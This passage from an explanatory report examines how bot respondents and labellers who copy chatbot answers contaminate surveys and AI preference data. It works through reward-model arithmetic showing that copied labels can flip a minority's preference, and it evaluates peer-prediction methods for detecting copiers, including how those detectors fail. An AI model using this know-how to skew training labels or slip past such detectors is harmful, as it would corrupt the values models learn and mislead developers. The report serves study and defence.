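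Refusal was a much bigger problem in a health study described in *Effective Recruitment or Bot Attack?*. The researchers received 503 responses to an online questionnaire and could confirm 27 as genuine, because those people went on to use a website in the second part of the study. The others might have been bots or people who lost interest. The researchers assumed they were bots, but on this evidence alone the contamination share could have been anything from zero to 95%.

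If refusal to take part in the audit depends only on traits the researcher knows for everyone, such as age or education, weighting the audit by those traits can correct for it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets out this condition for consumer panels, and advises companies to collect better human data or abandon the estimate if the condition isn't credible. Without assuming the condition, the researcher can only calculate bounds on human opinion.

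Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong narrow such bounds with a second source of evidence about the missing answers. Among people with the same true answer, this evidence must be unrelated to whether they responded, but it doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on customer-service conversations, a language model's reading of each conversation made the bounds for average satisfaction about 89% narrower. A survey might use respondents' written comments in the same way, but AI-written comments could violate this condition.

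An audit can also supply the missing figures for the other approaches. In the audit where all 500 people cooperated, 52 were not genuine, so ε was 10.4%, with a margin of about 2.7 points. Forty-three of the 52 had agreed, so Q was about 83%. Subtraction with these values gives 23.9%, almost the same as the direct correction. The researcher could also use 13%, roughly the top of the range for ε, as a ceiling on ε for other questions in the survey. This works for invented respondents, whose answers are all false, but not for people who asked a chatbot about only some of the questions.

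### The four approaches compared

| Approach | What the researcher must know | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Both ε and Q for the question and group | A single figure, such as 24.4% | A wrong ε or Q shifts the result, especially for rare views and heavily contaminated groups |
| Bounds | A ceiling on ε, and whether false answers are additional or replace real ones | A range, such as 22.2% to 33.3%, or 20% to 40% | The range misses the truth if the ceiling is too low, and can be too wide to use for rare views |
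| ExHuber and latent-class models | How genuine answers behave, and how contaminated ones differ | An estimate of genuine opinion, usually with an interval, and an estimate of ε | The results can be precise but wrong if AI answers resemble human ones, or if sincere people have unusual views |
| Verified subsample | Who is genuine in a random part of the sample, or what those people really think | A corrected figure with a margin of error, such as 24% ± 2.1 points | Bias returns if fakes pass verification, or if refusal is related to opinion |

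## Contaminated preference data in AI training

Readers of a survey can discount a result that looks wrong. But when developers train a model on people's answers, errors in those answers carry over into the model's behavior, and its users never see the data.

Preference data usually consists of comparisons. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe the standard dataset, in which each entry has a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response somebody preferred. Developers use the labels to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. If some labellers asked a chatbot which response was better, the reward model learns partly from that chatbot's preferences.

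### Where the answers come from

Large developers employ full-time annotators to label responses, and some also collect labels from users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose filtering such labels by having users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model, then discarding the labels of users whose choices look random. This filter catches inattentive users, but it would probably miss a user who copied another chatbot's choices, because those choices would tend to favour the stronger model.

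Researchers who study disagreement have recruited more varied groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. They held 8,011 conversations with language models, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses with a slider. The researchers asked participants not to use AI to write their answers and warned that anyone who did would not be paid, but took no technical steps to prevent it. One of the researchers read 100 samples of the writing and judged none to be AI-written. An AI-text detector gave 11 of the 46 longer samples a score above 1%, and a second reader judged all 11 to be human-written.

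Readers found no AI text in 100 samples, but the true share could still be almost 4%, even if they made no mistakes. The check also covered only writing, not the slider ratings that would train a reward model. Heavy contamination still seems unlikely, because moving a slider takes less effort than asking a chatbot where to put it, and the chat histories discussed earlier showed AI help in only about 1% of Prolific submissions.

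*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour. About 9% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Auditors also read samples of the annotators' written reasons for their choices. The project removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. Grounds for removal included pasting in feedback and appearing to write it with AI.

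Any current chatbot would pass an attention test like this, so the written reasons were the main defence against AI. They could also mislead the auditors, because the project asked for reasons in English even from people who had compared responses in Italian or Hindi. Some of these people may have used a chatbot only to translate an honest reason, and removing them would have lost a genuine preference. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations and the most active contributed 249, so one undetected AI user could count almost ten times as much as a typical person.

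Other projects reuse the data. For *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset about values, researchers used about 54,000 Community Alignment entries from India and 33,000 from Brazil as a baseline, so any contamination in those entries would also affect the comparison.

Surveys also serve as benchmarks of whether models share the public's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had YouGov survey 15,000 adults in the same five countries, matched to each population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. The result depends partly on how well YouGov screened its opt-in panels. Respondents chose between responses that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores. (The analysis leaves out every choice of a standard response from the Llama model, which Americans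 picked 61% of the time, so it probably overstates the mismatch.)

AI respondents would make the models look more representative than they are. If 5% of the respondents had been AI agents with preferences inside the models' range, the share of real people with preferences in that range would be (41 − 5) ÷ 95, or about 38%, instead of 41%. Benchmarks that use Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel are less prone to this error.

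### Asking the public directly

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In June 2023, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about AI safety for the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, and OpenAI agreed to respond to the results. Anthropic worked with the same organisation to draft principles for its chatbot, Claude. According to DailyAI, 1,094 Americans took part, and one partner was PureSpectrum, which supplies survey respondents. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers gathered views on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

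For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, which it describes as a shared framework for training. It did not name the recruitment platform or describe any check for AI use.

The main result is fairly robust to this contamination. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. If 5% of participants had copied their answers from a chatbot that agreed with the model 95% of the time, agreement among the rest would still be about 79%.

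The criteria that participants wrote are more exposed to AI contamination. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria from this exercise in *CoVal*, some pre-written and some added by participants. Only the person who added a criterion rated it. The full version weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. One person's criterion therefore counts half as much as a criterion that 16 people rated equally highly, so a single AI-assisted participant could noticeably change the score for a prompt. The researchers used language models to remove unclear or contradictory criteria, but this would probably leave fluent AI text in place and might remove criteria that people wrote honestly but in a hurry.

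Removing AI answers would not make these groups representative. According to OpenAI, some teams it funded to gather public input found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

### How contaminated labels change the scores

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preferences into scores. If a share p of people prefer response A to response B, then

score of A − score of B = log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

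The right-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.41. If 20% of the labels come from a model that picks A 95% of the time, the observed share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%, or 67%, and the gap rises to 0.71. The 7-point error in the share increases the gap by about three quarters. At a more realistic 1% contamination, the gap would be 0.42.

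The next stage of training can greatly magnify the difference. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high-scoring responses but penalise it for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Suppose the original model produced A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained model would produce A 60% of the time from clean labels and 67% from contaminated ones, matching the labels in both cases. But developers often choose a much smaller β. With β = 0.1, B would appear 1.7% of the time after training on clean labels and 0.08% after training on contaminated ones. Contamination would make B, which 40% of people prefer, about 20 times rarer. Most of B's decline would still come from the training method, since training on clean labels would reduce its share from 50%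 to 1.7%.

Contamination can hide or reverse a small group's majority preference. Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model for a religious minority, 60% of whom prefer B. If 20% of the labels come from the same AI, B's share falls to 49%, and the group appears evenly divided. At 30% contamination, it falls to 43.5%, and the reward model favours the response most of the group rejects. Earlier evidence suggests that false respondents can cluster in small groups, so a dataset with little contamination overall could still have this problem.

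Models rarely choose uncommon answers when they have to pick one, so labels copied from a model will usually favour views that are already common or that the model's developers encouraged. Copying does not harm a minority preference that the model happens to share.

### Training on earlier models' opinions

When a label is copied from an AI, the new model learns an older model's preference. Whether this error fades or persists depends on how the developer trains the model. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A, that an AI picks A 95% of the time and that a fifth of the labels are copies. If each new model reproduces the shares in its labels, and labellers then copy that model, fresh human labels gradually correct the error. A's share falls from 95% to 67%, then 61.4%, then 60.3%.

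If each model instead almost always gives the higher-scoring response, the error can persist indefinitely. Suppose 55% of people prefer B, but the old model picks A 95% of the time and a fifth of labels are copied from it. A then receives 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 95%, or 55% of the labels, so the next model also picks A, and labellers who copy that model keep A ahead. B would win only if more than about 61% of people preferred it. With 1% of labels copied, B would need only about 50.5%, so copying could change the result only when people were almost evenly split.

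Sehgal and colleagues found that Prolific workers sometimes ask ChatGPT for help with ratings and multiple-choice questions. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language models and showed that the models' preferences can differ systematically from people's, even after correcting for the order of the responses. Their method uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust for the difference, but it works only if researchers know which labels came from AI.

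Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that AI labels can change the values a model expresses. They had GPT-4o pick the most traditional response in each set of four and trained Llama models on its choices. In one test, the trained model's responses were more traditional than the original's 82% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so any errors in its judgment could affect both the labels and the evaluation. Every label came from an AI instructed to favour tradition, so we can't infer from this test what a few copied labels would do.

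The training worked only when the four responses differed enough in the values they expressed. With responses generated in the usual way, the result was no better than chance (50%). In a related test on everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four responses contained at least one traditional response. That share rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values. People can't choose an answer they weren't offered, so even genuine labels can miss what they would have preferred. This may distort preference data more than the small share of copied labels does.

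The effect on released chatbots is still only inferred. No published experiment appears to have mixed copied labels with human ones at realistic rates and then measured the trained model's opinions. No one has shown that a chatbot favours a particular view because labellers copied an earlier model.

### When an AI label is more accurate

Language models can label some material more accurately than paid workers, according to several studies cited in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). If the question is which of two summaries contains a factual error, a correct label is useful even if a worker copied it from a model.

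The correct answer to which response a person prefers is that person's own preference, so an AI can be right only by predicting it. A model that predicts the same preference for everyone must be wrong about some people if their preferences differ. In the experiments with GPT-4o, the model identified the more secular response 80% to 84% of the time, depending on the language, when tested on responses that researchers had labelled by hand. A developer cannot infer from this accuracy how many people want the secular response.

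Some tasks, such as labeling hateful comments, involve both applying a definition and making a personal judgment. An AI may apply the definition more consistently than people do, but a researcher who wants to know how people differ in what they find hateful needs their own answers.

### Finding copied answers without any text

Detectors that examine writing can't check multiple-choice labels, which contain none. Zhang, Pang and colleagues instead compare workers' answers with each other, an approach called *peer prediction*. Whoever commissioned the labels asks an AI the same questions, then checks whether two workers agree more than the AI's answers would explain.

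To score a worker, the method goes through the questions on which the AI gave a particular answer, and pairs the worker with a randomly chosen peer. In the simplest case, with two possible answers,

score = how often they agree on the same question − how often the worker's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another

The method repeats this for each answer the AI gave and averages the results, weighted by how common each answer was. With more than two options, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance.

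Suppose that, among the questions on which the AI chose A, people choose A 80% of the time on half and 20% of the time on the other half. Two careful workers agree on the same question with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. They agree across different questions 50% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.18. A worker who copied the AI would always choose A and match a careful worker 50% of the time in both comparisons, for a score of zero. A worker who clicked at random would also score zero.

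The method guarantees that honest work earns the highest score under either of two sets of assumptions. The first covers every form of cheating, but requires that a cheater's AI answers reveal almost nothing about honest answers or other cheaters' answers beyond what the researcher's own AI answers reveal. This assumption failed in tests because AI answers remained correlated. The second, weaker set requires that, after accounting for the AI's answers, careful workers agree with each other more than cheaters agree with careful workers or with other cheaters. It covers people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, and it generally held when the researcher and the cheater used the same model. A researcher who doesn't know which model cheaters used can calculate a score with each likely model and keep the lowest score.

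Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 questions. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied an AI, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The copied answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral, which are all old models now.

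The table gives the results when the cheaters copied GPT-4. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Correlated agreement* is the same score without the AI's answers, and the *error-rate model* estimates how often each worker is wrong. The other baseline counts only matches that differ from the AI's answer.

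| Labels | Correlated agreement | Error-rate model | Matches that differ from the AI | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 84% | 81% | 75% | 85% |
| Offensive | 92% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic | 89% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 70% | 68% | 70% | 85% |

The new score was slightly better on the social media comments and much better on preferences, which matter most here. It was also more reliable across different mixtures of cheaters in the preference data, where its 10th percentile was 77% and every baseline's was 45% or lower. The older methods worked well when few workers copied an AI or when each used a different model, so the advantage could be small at the rates measured on Prolific. The researchers treated all the original workers as honest, although some may already have been cheating.

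Even 85% would be too low to justify removing workers automatically. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers copy an AI, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. A cutoff that removed 10% of the honest workers, or 95 people, would catch about 29 of the 50 copiers.

Those 95 would not be random. In the worked case, a person who sincerely agreed with the AI on every question would score zero, the same as someone who copied its answers. A person who consistently took the less popular side would match a typical peer on only 20% of the questions and score −0.30, worse than the copier. The method treats agreement between people as evidence of careful work, which makes sense when they are all trying to find the same truth. In research on values, removing low scorers could delete the minority views the researcher wanted to record.

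The method also needs several people to answer the same questions. PRISM lacks shared questions because its participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered, which would be enough to try the method.
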